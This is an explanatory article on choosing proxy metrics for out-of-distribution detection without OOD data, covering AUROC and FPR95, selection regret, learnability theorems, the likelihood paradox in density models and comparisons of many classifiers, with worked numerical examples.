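# Choosing a proxy metric for out-of-distribution detection when no out-of-distribution data is available

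## The problem of choosing a detector without examples of what it must detect

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Researchers call inputs from the training source in-distribution (ID) and all others OOD. An ordinary classifier returns one of its known classes for any input. For example, a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses will eventually receive, in a clinic, a photograph of a ninth condition or of skin with no lesion, and it will still return one of the eight. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, use a similar example to argue that a deployed model needs both accurate predictions on familiar images and some signal of whether an image is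 familiar enough for a reliable prediction.

The developers of such a detector have thousands of images of the eight diagnoses but no collection of the images it must catch, because nobody can say in advance what those will be. They must still choose between ways of training the network, between saved copies of it and between detection methods. Ideally they would compare the options on the unknown conditions that the clinic will meet. Without images of those conditions, they use a proxy metric, a quantity that needs no real OOD data, and hope that it correlates with detection performance. *MetaOOD* (2024), which covers automatic detector selection, describes most existing practice as trial and error or rule of thumb. The simplest approach it lists is to use a popular detector without any selection process.

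### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold λ. The score is a number computed for each input x, usually higher for familiar inputs. The detector accepts x as ID if S(x) is at least λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute the score from an already trained network without changing the network.

The standard baseline detector scores an input by its maximum softmax probability, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier's last layer produces a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the score is the largest of them. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.58.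 An unfamiliar image tends to produce no dominant logit, so its score tends to be lower.

A classifier's top probability can help detect out-of-distribution inputs even though it is a poor measure of how far to trust a prediction, because detection only requires those inputs to score lower than in-distribution ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. A randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

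The 90% in that experiment is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts as λ decreases. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

Suppose five images of known diagnoses (ID) score 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.62, and four images of unknown conditions (OOD) score 0.95, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.40. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image gives 20 pairs. The OOD image at 0.95 scores below two of the ID images, the one at 0.71 below four, and the other two below all five. The ID image therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%.

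The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only five ID images, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so λ is 0.62. It then also accepts two of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 50%. This measure depends heavily on the least typical ID images. If the lesion that scored 0.62 had scored 0.39 instead, FPR95 would be 100%, while the AUROC would have fallen only to 70%.

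Published FPR95 figures need careful reading because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers disagree about which class counts as positive. Under the opposite convention, FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, which is 60% in the example. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, but it ignores how far apart the two groups of scores lie. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that benchmarks in effect set a new threshold for each OOD test set, whereas a clinic needs one threshold for all incoming images.

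The same toy example shows why choosing a detector is hard. A second saved copy of the network could give identical outputs on the five familiar images but score the four unknown ones at 0.98, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.40. The AUROC would then be 55% instead of 80%, yet any metric computed from the outputs on the familiar images would be the same for both copies. Anyone who chooses a detector by such a metric assumes that real training rarely produces networks that match on familiar images but differ this much on unknown ones.

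### New classes and changed conditions

The term "out-of-distribution" is also used for a related problem, OOD generalization, and results about one problem do not automatically apply to the other. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system whose training images all show sunny weather. The system should still recognize a car in the snow, which requires generalization, and it should reject a deer if deer are not among the known classes, which requires detection. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same distinction, associating generalization with covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the set of labels stays the same, and detection with semantic shift, where new classes appear.

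For the lesion classifier, a new camera is a covariate shift and a ninth condition is a semantic shift. A proxy that predicts accuracy on the new camera's images may not predict whether the detector will catch the ninth condition. The two aims can even conflict. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily reject known classes whose appearance had changed. Such a detector does well on far-OOD data, which plainly differ from the ID data, and much worse on near-OOD data, which closely resemble the ID data.

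Some recent work has yet another goal, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls failure detection, in contrast to the classical goal of detecting new classes. The classical goal is the relevant one for the lesion classifier, because an image of a ninth condition needs flagging when none of the eight possible answers is correct.

### Four decisions and three candidate proxies

A developer needs a proxy for four decisions. They must first choose a training recipe, which includes the loss, the alterations made to the training images and the length of the schedule. They must then choose which checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, to deploy. The third decision is which detector to use, such as maximum softmax probability or the distance from an image to its nearest neighbours among the training images, measured in the network's internal features. Most detectors also have settings to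 choose, such as the number of neighbours.

Three recipes with ten checkpoints each, five detectors and six settings per detector make 900 candidates. A developer can't safely make these choices one at a time. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one network architecture and found that the interaction between model and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either factor alone. They tuned the detectors that had adjustable settings on held-out data that included OOD samples, which is the usual benchmark protocol but is not possible for the lesion developers.

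Without out-of-distribution data, practitioners can still compute validation accuracy, the share of held-out in-distribution (ID) images that the network classifies correctly, and validation loss, the average training objective on the same images. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. An image whose correct class gets probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one whose correct class gets 0.60 adds 0.51. Both are classified correctly, so the loss can change while the accuracy stays the same.

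Density-model likelihood is the other natural candidate. A density model assigns a probability density to each input, or to the network's internal features for that input. A detector can use this density as its score and flag inputs where it is low. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) discusses a variant that divides the density under an ID model by the density under an assumed model of OOD data. The proxy metric, however, is the mean log-density of held-out ID examples, which measures how well the density model fits familiar data.

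These quantities are not equally useful for all four decisions. Validation accuracy measures only the classifier, so it stays the same whichever post-hoc detector the developer attaches and however they set it. At best, it can help with choosing recipes and checkpoints. A developer can use density-model likelihood to compare settings of a density-based detector, but it gives no common scale for comparing that detector with maximum softmax probability.

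### How to judge a proxy

Researchers can check a proxy only where they have OOD data. They compute the proxy from ID data for many candidates, measure each candidate's AUROC on OOD test sets, and compare the two lists. They usually summarize the comparison with a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 if the proxy puts the candidates in the same order as AUROC, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

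A developer uses only one candidate, however, and what matters to them is how good that one is. Selection regret measures this directly:

regret = (best AUROC among all candidates) − (AUROC of the candidate with the best proxy value).

*Which Model to Transfer?* (Renggli, Susano Pinto et al., 2020) defines regret more generally for the choice of a pre-trained network. The proxy shortlists B models, the user trains all B further on the new task, and the regret is the gap between the best model overall and the best on the shortlist. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses a similar top-k regret for choosing datasets. Without OOD data, the developer cannot do this second round of testing, so the shortlist has to be one model long.

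A proxy's correlation with AUROC can be a poor guide to its regret. Suppose ten checkpoints have AUROCs of 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 82 and 90%, and a proxy orders the seven worst correctly but reverses the top three. Its Spearman correlation is .95, which most papers would report as a success. But the developer ends up with the checkpoint at 74%, a regret of 16 points, compared with an average of 19 points for choosing at random. A proxy that ranks the best checkpoint first but reverses the other nine has a correlation of −.45 and zero regret.

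The correlation in the first case is high because the proxy separates poor checkpoints from middling ones, which is the easy part of the problem. Spearman's coefficient counts a mistake among the poor checkpoints as heavily as a mistake among the best. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) makes this criticism for checkpoint selection and proposes a weighted version that emphasises the candidates with high proxy values. Regret ignores how the proxy ranked the candidates that were not selected, so *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) treats the two measures as complementary.

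Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much regret a given correlation allows when one of K candidates is chosen for each of one or more tasks. Viola proves that a correlation r guarantees nothing about regret unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. At r = .9, there is no guarantee with 15 or more candidates, and with 900 candidates r would have to exceed about .998. Rank correlations are no better, since with ten candidates even a Spearman coefficient of .996 allows the largest possible loss. These are worst cases, and when Viola simulated evaluators with random errors, the bound was 31 to 180 times the regret that occurred. Still, a correlation of .9 alone doesn't ensure that the top candidates are ranked correctly.

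Regret also depends on the pool of candidates. Renggli and colleagues tested the practice of picking whichever pre-trained network has the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. Among 15 networks trained on ImageNet, this method found the best one for 12 of 19 tasks. In two pools that also contained specialist networks trained on other data, 30% of the tasks had a relative regret above 25%, meaning that a better choice would have removed over a quarter of the remaining errors. Renggli and colleagues conclude that regret is better than correlation for evaluating selection methods, which seems right for a developer about to deploy one model.

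### Flat, noisy or reversed

A proxy can fail in three ways. First, it can be flat, meaning that it hardly changes between candidates whose detection performance differs. In one scatter plot in *Three New Validators*, models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all have roughly the same proxy value. The choice among them is then arbitrary, and a larger validation set does not help.

Alternatively, the proxy may vary with detection performance, but by less than its sampling error. In principle, more validation data can fix this.

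The worst case is a proxy that tends to rank worse detectors higher, because choosing by it is worse than choosing at random. Krumpl and colleagues found a hint of this for accuracy, which had a rank correlation of −.08 with OOD detection performance among models at least as accurate as the baseline. A developer can tell from ID data alone that proxy values are tied or that their error bars overlap, but not that the proxy is reversed, since a reversed proxy can still separate the candidates clearly and repeatably.

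Suppose a checkpoint of the lesion classifier correctly classifies 95.0% of 10,000 validation images. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. This sampling error makes it hard to rank the checkpoint against another that reaches 95.2%, even though their AUROCs may differ by several points.

Gaps of that size occur between training recipes. Krumpl and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.63% and an AUROC of 89.7% for a network trained with AugMix, a method of altering the training images. A network trained with MixUp, another such method, has an accuracy of 77.55% and an AUROC of 84.1%. A third network, trained with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, has an accuracy of 77.37% and an AUROC of 79.0%. The AUROCs differ by up to 10.7 points although the accuracies differ by at most 0.26 points, and each accuracy would have a standard error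 of about 0.19 points even with 50,000 test images.

The standard error of 0.22 points applies to the accuracy of a single checkpoint. Developers normally test both checkpoints on the same images, so the standard error of the difference depends on how often the two disagree. If m is the number of images that exactly one of them classifies correctly, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √m / 10,000. The gap between 95.0% and 95.2% is 20 images. With m = 900, about what two unrelated sets of mistakes would produce, the standard error is 0.30 points and the gap could easily be chance. With m = 100, it is 0.10 points and the gap is two standard errors. If the checkpoints come from neighbouring points of one run and m is only 30, it falls to 0.055 points and the gap is almost certainly real. Even then, the checkpoint that is better at classifying the eight known diagnoses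 may not be better at flagging the ninth.

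## Theory: what in-distribution data can and cannot reveal

The toy example of two network copies that agree on five familiar images extends to all possible familiar images. Let A be the support of the ID distribution, which is the set of inputs that the ID source can produce. For any detector score S, we can define two new scores, S₁ and S₂, that both equal S on A. Outside A, S₁ is lower than every value that S takes on A, and S₂ is higher. For example, maximum softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, so S₁ could be −1 outside A and S₂ could be 2.

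Any metric computed from ID data depends only on the scores at points of A, so it has the same value for both detectors, however large the validation set. But if all the OOD inputs lie outside A, S₁ has an AUROC of 100% and S₂ has an AUROC of 0%. The same construction works for whole networks. Two classifiers with identical logits on A have the same validation accuracy and loss, but their logits elsewhere can be anything. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) makes the general point that, without assumptions, a network's outputs on OOD samples can be arbitrarily bad.

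The developer can't simply use S₁, which flags everything outside A, because nobody knows where A ends. The developers of the lesion classifier have thousands of photographs from A, but a new photograph will differ from all of them even if it shows a familiar diagnosis. They have to guess how far A extends beyond the sample, and a guess that works for one kind of unknown condition may be wrong for another.

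### Learning from ID data alone

In learning theory, the standard test of whether such a guess can be reliable is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, has a high probability of returning a rule whose error is close to the lowest in the class. The number of examples needed may depend on the required closeness and probability, but not on the distribution the examples come from. In ordinary classification, any finite class of rules is PAC-learnable, so a developer with 900 candidate classifiers can very likely find a nearly optimal one by collecting enough validation images.

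Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether OOD detection has a similar guarantee. In their setup, a learner receives only ID examples and returns a rule that is tested on a mix of ID and OOD inputs. They prove that if every pair of ID and OOD distributions is possible, a class of rules is not learnable if it contains two that flag different inputs. Under AUROC, a class of scores is not learnable if two of them rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. The 900 candidate detectors in the lesion example would certainly meet that condition, so no amount of ID validation data guarantees a good choice among them.

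The proof uses the necessary condition that the lowest achievable error on the mix equals the weighted sum of the lowest achievable ID and OOD errors, so a single rule has to be nearly best at both tasks. This condition fails when the two distributions overlap. A rule can avoid all false alarms by accepting every image, or all misses by flagging every image, but it cannot avoid both on images that either distribution could have produced.

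This result alone is not very worrying, because "any pair" includes OOD data identical to the ID data, which nobody expects to detect. The more serious problem is that the difficulty remains when the two supports are disjoint. Fang and colleagues show that a class can then still be unlearnable even if its VC dimension is finite, which is normally enough for ordinary classification. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way, and it is finite for standard neural networks. Fang and colleagues also find that, for fully connected networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but this hardly helps, since a learner with no other assumption can do little better than accept the exact images it has already seen.

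A deployed lesion classifier should also decline to answer when it would probably confuse two familiar diagnoses. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study this combined task, selective classification with OOD inputs. The aim is to minimize

(1 − w) × (error on accepted ID inputs) + w × (share of OOD inputs accepted),

while accepting at least a share t of the ID inputs. They prove that an optimal rule rejects an input when the following quantity exceeds a threshold:

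s(x) = r(x) + [w t / (1 − w)] × Q(x)/P(x).

Here r(x) is the classifier's expected error on x, and P and Q are the ID and OOD densities. With w = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the factor in brackets is 0.9. An image with an expected error of 0.05 has s = 0.14 if the OOD density at that image is a tenth of the ID density, and s = 1.85 if it is twice the ID density. A developer can estimate r and P from ID data, but those data contain no information about Q.

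Franc and colleagues then prove that the selective task is not PAC-learnable from ID data alone if the class contains two different rules for accepting inputs. Their proof uses a problem that Fang and colleagues had already shown to be unlearnable, in which a false alarm has loss a, an accepted OOD input has loss b, and a share π of the inputs is OOD. As in the selective task, the optimal rule compares r(x) plus a multiple of Q(x)/P(x) with a threshold. Setting π = w, b = t and a equal to the threshold of the selective task gives both problems the same optimal rule. Franc and colleagues show that if a rule comes within ε₁ of the best selective risk and falls short of the required acceptance rate by at most ε₂, its expected loss in the other problem is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the minimum. An algorithm that learned the selective task to any precision would therefore also learn the other problem,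 which is impossible.

Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to try to learn the task efficiently from ID data without assumptions about the distributions. Their method adds an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD inputs, which a developer could record from a running system. These inputs supply the missing information about Q, but only after deployment has begun.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

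*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) weakens the usual requirement of uniform learnability to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that suffices for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability still requires the algorithm to succeed on every pair, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the pair, with no upper limit across pairs.

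Disjoint supports are not enough even for this weaker goal. Infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample, and in some of them a given unseen input is OOD. The learner must therefore either risk accepting OOD data or raise constant false alarms by flagging unseen inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share π of inputs is OOD, no learning rule has an expected error below π(1 − π) for all such pairs, which is 25% when π = 0.5. Their counterexample uses a class with a VC dimension of 1 and also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

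Detection becomes learnable once the learner may assume something more about the data:

| Assumption in addition to disjoint supports | Rule the learner can use | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input | Accept inputs within τ of a training example | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
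| The ID or the OOD density changes only gradually (Hölder continuity) | Accept regions of high estimated ID density, or small balls around training examples | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The ID region is convex | – | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The ID region is convex and ID data have a density | Accept the convex hull of the training examples | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

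The assumption about τ is a formal version of far-OOD detection, and the matching rule is close to the nearest-neighbour detectors that practitioners already use. Fang and colleagues also find that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, but they call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri's gradual-density assumption is a partial answer because it lets the two regions be arbitrarily close together, as long as there is little probability near the border.

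Garov and Chaudhuri give an algorithm for every learnable case, but the distance-based and density-based ones need constants such as τ beforehand. τ is a distance to the OOD data, so ID data cannot supply it. Suppose τ is 2 and the lesion developers choose the radius of the balls by the share of validation images accepted. A radius of 2 might accept 90% of those images and no OOD images, while a radius of 5 might accept 99% and most images of unknown conditions. Choosing by the ID metric always favours the larger radius, and increasing the radius beyond τ can only increase the number of OOD images accepted.

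### The likelihood gap

For density models it is possible to write down exactly what the validation loss leaves out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a textbook identity. Let p be the density model, and let E_P denote an average over ID data. Then

E_P[log p(x)] = E_P[log P(x)] − E_P[log (P(x)/p(x))] = −H(P) − KL(P||p).

H(P), the entropy, is the average of −log P(x) and is larger for more spread-out distributions. KL(P||p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p fits P and is zero only for a perfect fit. The same identity holds for OOD data, with Q in place of P. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected gap in log-likelihood between ID and OOD inputs:

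gap = H(Q) + KL(Q||p) − H(P) − KL(P||p).

A detector that flags low densities needs this gap to be positive. The validation loss of a density model is the average of −log p(x) on held-out ID data, so it estimates H(P) + KL(P||p). It contains no information about the two terms that involve Q. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) perturbs inputs to raise the entropy of OOD data, because KL(Q||p) cannot be controlled without access to Q.

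When a developer compares two models of the same data, both entropies cancel. Suppose the second model has been trained further and its validation loss is 1 nat lower (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when using natural logarithms). If the average log-density of the OOD data stays the same, the gap is 1 nat larger. But if the further training also raises the average OOD log-density by 3 nats, perhaps because the model has learned something that all photographs share, the gap shrinks by 2 nats even though the validation loss has improved.

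Even a perfect model can have a negative gap. Let the ID data follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, P = N(0, I), and let p equal P, so that no model can have a lower expected validation loss. Let the OOD data be half as spread out in every direction, Q = N(0, 0.25 I). The log-density of a point is

log p(x) = −50 log(2π) − |x|²/2,

where |x|² is its squared distance from the origin. This averages 100 for ID points and 25 for OOD points. The mean log-density is therefore −91.9 − 50 = −141.9 nats for ID data and −91.9 − 12.5 = −104.4 nats for OOD data. The formula gives the same answer: H(Q) is 72.6, KL(Q||p) is 31.8, H(P) is 141.9 and KL(P||p) is 0, so the gap is −37.5 nats. The model fits the OOD data badly, but their low entropy more than makes up for it.

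The average gap can be negative even when most individual points are in the right order, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often the order is wrong. If the average gap is negative, a random OOD point scores above a random ID point with probability at least 1 − σ²/gap², where σ² is the sum of the variances of the two log-densities. Here σ² is 53.1, so the probability is at least 96% and the AUROC is at most 4%. The actual AUROC is practically zero.

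If Q were instead N(0, 4 I), twice as spread out as the ID data, the same model would do very well, with a gap of +150 nats and an AUROC of practically 100%. The validation loss is identical in both cases.

One possible fix for the detector is a typicality test, which flags log-densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. This test catches both kinds of Gaussian OOD data, but it misses a tight cluster of OOD points around (10, 0, …, 0), because their squared distance from the origin is about 100, the same as for typical ID points. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise this kind of case against typicality tests, which account for the entropy of the ID data but not of the incoming data.

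The Gaussian example depends on P and Q having overlapping supports. If the supports are disjoint, a perfect model gives OOD inputs a density of zero, KL(Q||p) is infinite and detection is flawless. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may therefore be partly responsible for failures on real images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), whose argument Fang and colleagues summarize, hold that very small estimation errors are enough to cause such failures.

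A small change to the example supports them. If the model moves 0.1% of its probability into a cube with sides of 0.1, the expected validation loss rises by at most 0.001 nats, so a model with this defect can easily have a lower loss than one without it. But the cube has a volume of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the log-density inside it is about +223 nats, some 365 nats above the ID average. Which explanation is right matters little for choosing a model, because validation loss can miss the failure in either case.

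### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection to using density as a score. They start from the principle that an invertible change in the numbers used to describe an object loses no information. Given unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should therefore classify the object the same way under either description. For example, whether a point is an anomaly should not depend on whether its position is written in Cartesian or polar coordinates.

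Densities violate the principle. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density at the new point f(x) is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)|, the Jacobian determinant, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose points a and b have densities 0.8 and 0.2. A transformation that stretches distances eightfold around a and leaves the neighbourhood of b alone changes the densities to 0.1 and 0.2. Now a looks like the anomaly, although nothing about the objects has changed.

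Le Lan and Dinh then show that a change of coordinates can make the distribution uniform. In one dimension, this means replacing each value by its cumulative probability, and a similar construction works in any number of dimensions. Every point then has a density of 1, so neither density nor typicality can single out an anomaly. They also show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. If a target score s(x) is continuous and stays above some positive number, stretching a single coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x) makes the density in the new coordinates exactly s(x), even if s reverses the original order.

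Le Lan and Dinh prove that requiring the coordinates to follow a standard form, such as a Gaussian, does not help in two or more dimensions. For any inlier and any outlier, some continuous invertible map exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small region so that the two points swap places, then undoes the first step.

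The transformations in these proofs are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to defeat a detector. They reply that cameras, image processing and downsampling also transform the data, and nobody chose those steps with anomaly detection in mind. They illustrate this with an image of black pixels, a few white ones and a few in a single dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but black and white have the same density, about 10⁻³, because the shades of black cover a range of colours 1,000 times larger than the white. Only the grey has a lower density, at 10⁻⁴.

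A change of coordinates adds the same constant, the average of log |det J(x)| over the validation data, to every density model's validation loss. The models' ranking by validation loss therefore stays the same, even though their AUROCs can change completely. In the gap formula, both KL terms stay the same and only the entropies change. A ranking by validation loss thus cannot reflect how well the chosen coordinates suit the detection task.

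Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the missing assumption explicit, for example by scoring inputs with the ratio of the ID density to a background density that represents possible anomalies. The Jacobian determinants cancel, so the ratio does not depend on the coordinates. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy H(Q) also cancels from the ratio's average over OOD data. The developer still has to choose the background, which amounts to a guess about Q.

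### Why tabular data cause less trouble

These results show that density-based detection can fail, but not how often it does. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a normalizing flow, a density model that uses an invertible network to map data to a simple distribution, on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest mean AUROC of the 14 methods, at 85.8%. Its AUROC fell below 50% on only one dataset, where most of the other methods also scored below 50%.

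Kim and colleagues count a failure as counterintuitive only if most rival detectors beat the flow and every one that does leads by more than a set margin. This definition is demanding, since one rival with a tiny lead is enough to rule a failure out. But their conclusion does not depend on it, because no rival beat the flow by more than 17 percentage points on any dataset.

The first of their two explanations is the number of dimensions. Most of the tabular datasets have fewer than 100 features, while even the small images in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values. If the features are independent and the entropy difference H(P) − H(Q) exceeds KL(Q||P), a lower bound on the gap becomes more negative in proportion to the number of dimensions. In the Gaussian example, each dimension contributes −0.375 nats, and the AUROC falls from about 30% in one dimension to 20% in two, 8% in five and practically zero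 in 100.

In these figures, a low dimension makes the reversal milder but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they reduced photographs (ID) and images of house numbers (OOD) to fewer components. The AUROC rose from 8% with 1,024 components to 35% with 30, which is still worse than chance. Low dimension alone therefore cannot explain AUROCs well above 50% on tabular data, and the entropies must also tend to be more favourable there.

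The other explanation is correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which earlier work gives as the reason flows learn local pixel patterns instead of the content of an image. Kim and colleagues measure correlation roughly by dividing the estimated number of dimensions along which the data really vary by the number of features. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image datasets and between 39% and 81% for four tabular examples. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 50%. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because low ratios may be just as common on datasets where the flow did well.

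The study gives a developer with a table of patient records reason to expect that low density usually indicates an anomaly. It is weaker evidence that validation loss can be used to choose between flows. Kim and colleagues picked each method's settings by its average AUROC over the tabular datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. They also found that NICE, a simple flow, outperformed the more expressive RealNVP on every aggregate measure.

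### What the theory leaves open

The impossibility theorems cover every OOD distribution, including ones that no clinic will meet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A proxy can also work under such assumptions, but it needs another assumption about how training affects the candidates. S₁ and S₂ agree on A by construction, whereas a developer's candidates usually share an architecture, a training set and a training algorithm. If training tends to improve the treatment of familiar and unfamiliar images together, validation accuracy could rank those candidates well despite the theorems. ID data alone cannot prove that tendency, so researchers have to look for it in trained networks, using OOD data that the developer does not have.

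## Comparisons of many models: does validation accuracy rank them?

Several studies have tested whether more accurate classifiers are also better at flagging OOD images. Early comparisons found strong positive correlations. A later one, which varied only the training recipe, found that the correlation becomes negative among the more accurate networks.

### Where the belief comes from

It was not obvious beforehand that accuracy would help, because a classifier that separates the known classes very well might have features so specialised to them that it handles everything else badly. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) examined this concern in *Open-Set Recognition* for models that, like the lesion classifier, must classify images of known classes and flag images of unknown ones.

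They first trained a small network with three methods on several standard datasets, each time withholding some classes as the unknown ones. For example, they trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, or on 20 of the 200 in TinyImageNet. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was .95 between accuracy and AUROC.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it pools the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to flag, while TinyImageNet is hard on both counts. Suppose three networks trained on digits have accuracies of 99.5, 99.6 and 99.7% and AUROCs of 98, 97 and 96%, while three trained on photographs have accuracies of 80, 81 and 82% and AUROCs of 62, 61 and 60%. The pooled correlation is above .99, yet on each dataset the most accurate network is the worst detector. A developer has only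 one dataset, so the pooled correlation doesn't show whether accuracy would rank their networks correctly.

The second experiment avoids this problem because all its networks classify the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues took pre-trained networks from five families and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes, one "easy" and one "hard". They chose the other classes by their distance from the known classes in ImageNet's concept hierarchy. The correlation was .88 on the hard set and .63 on the easy set. Within the ResNet family, it was .99 and 1.00.

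ResNets share a design and differ mainly in depth, so the near-perfect correlation probably means that larger networks are better at both tasks. The correlation helps a developer choose between a small and a large network, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two training recipes for the same network.

Vaze and colleagues also used the correlation to improve detection. They trained the standard classifier for longer, with stronger alterations of the training images and with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. They also used the largest logit as the score instead of the maximum softmax probability. Across six benchmarks, the AUROC was on average 15.6 points higher than previously published results for the baseline, and the changes to training alone account for 13.9 of those points. A leading specialised method, given similar training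 improvements, differed from this improved baseline by only 0.03 points on average. This suggested that much of the apparent progress in detection methods had come from better classification.

Vaze and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly classifies 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. They therefore expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated, and better calibrated networks to be less confident about new classes.

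The last step is the weak one, since calibration is defined on ID data and two perfectly calibrated networks can respond to unfamiliar images in opposite ways. Across their 56 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of only −.17 between calibration error and AUROC. The correlation had the expected sign, but it came almost entirely from networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause misclassification. It was weak or absent in the other groups.

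A better-known correlation concerns generalization to shifted images of the same classes, not detection of new classes. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a network's ID accuracy often very closely predicts its accuracy on such shifted images. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later found real datasets on which the two accuracies are inversely related.

### Galil and colleagues' comparison of 525 classifiers

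The largest comparison is by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, mainly using the maximum softmax probability as the score. The OOD images came from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes and many others. They removed classes that overlap with those 1,000, such as "bear", which includes ImageNet's "brown bear".

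They then built eleven difficulty levels for each classifier separately. They measured the classifier's average confidence on 150 images of each unknown class and sorted the classes by it. Each level is a group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in this order, from the lowest confidence (level 0) to the highest (level 10). They tested detection on separate images of the same classes. At level 10, detection is close to chance. One very hard class is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. Every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

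At levels 0 to 8, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was between .60 and .73. Galil and colleagues examined other factors, including the number of parameters and the size of the input images, but none predicted AUROC as well across these levels. At the two hardest levels, accuracy no longer predicted AUROC.

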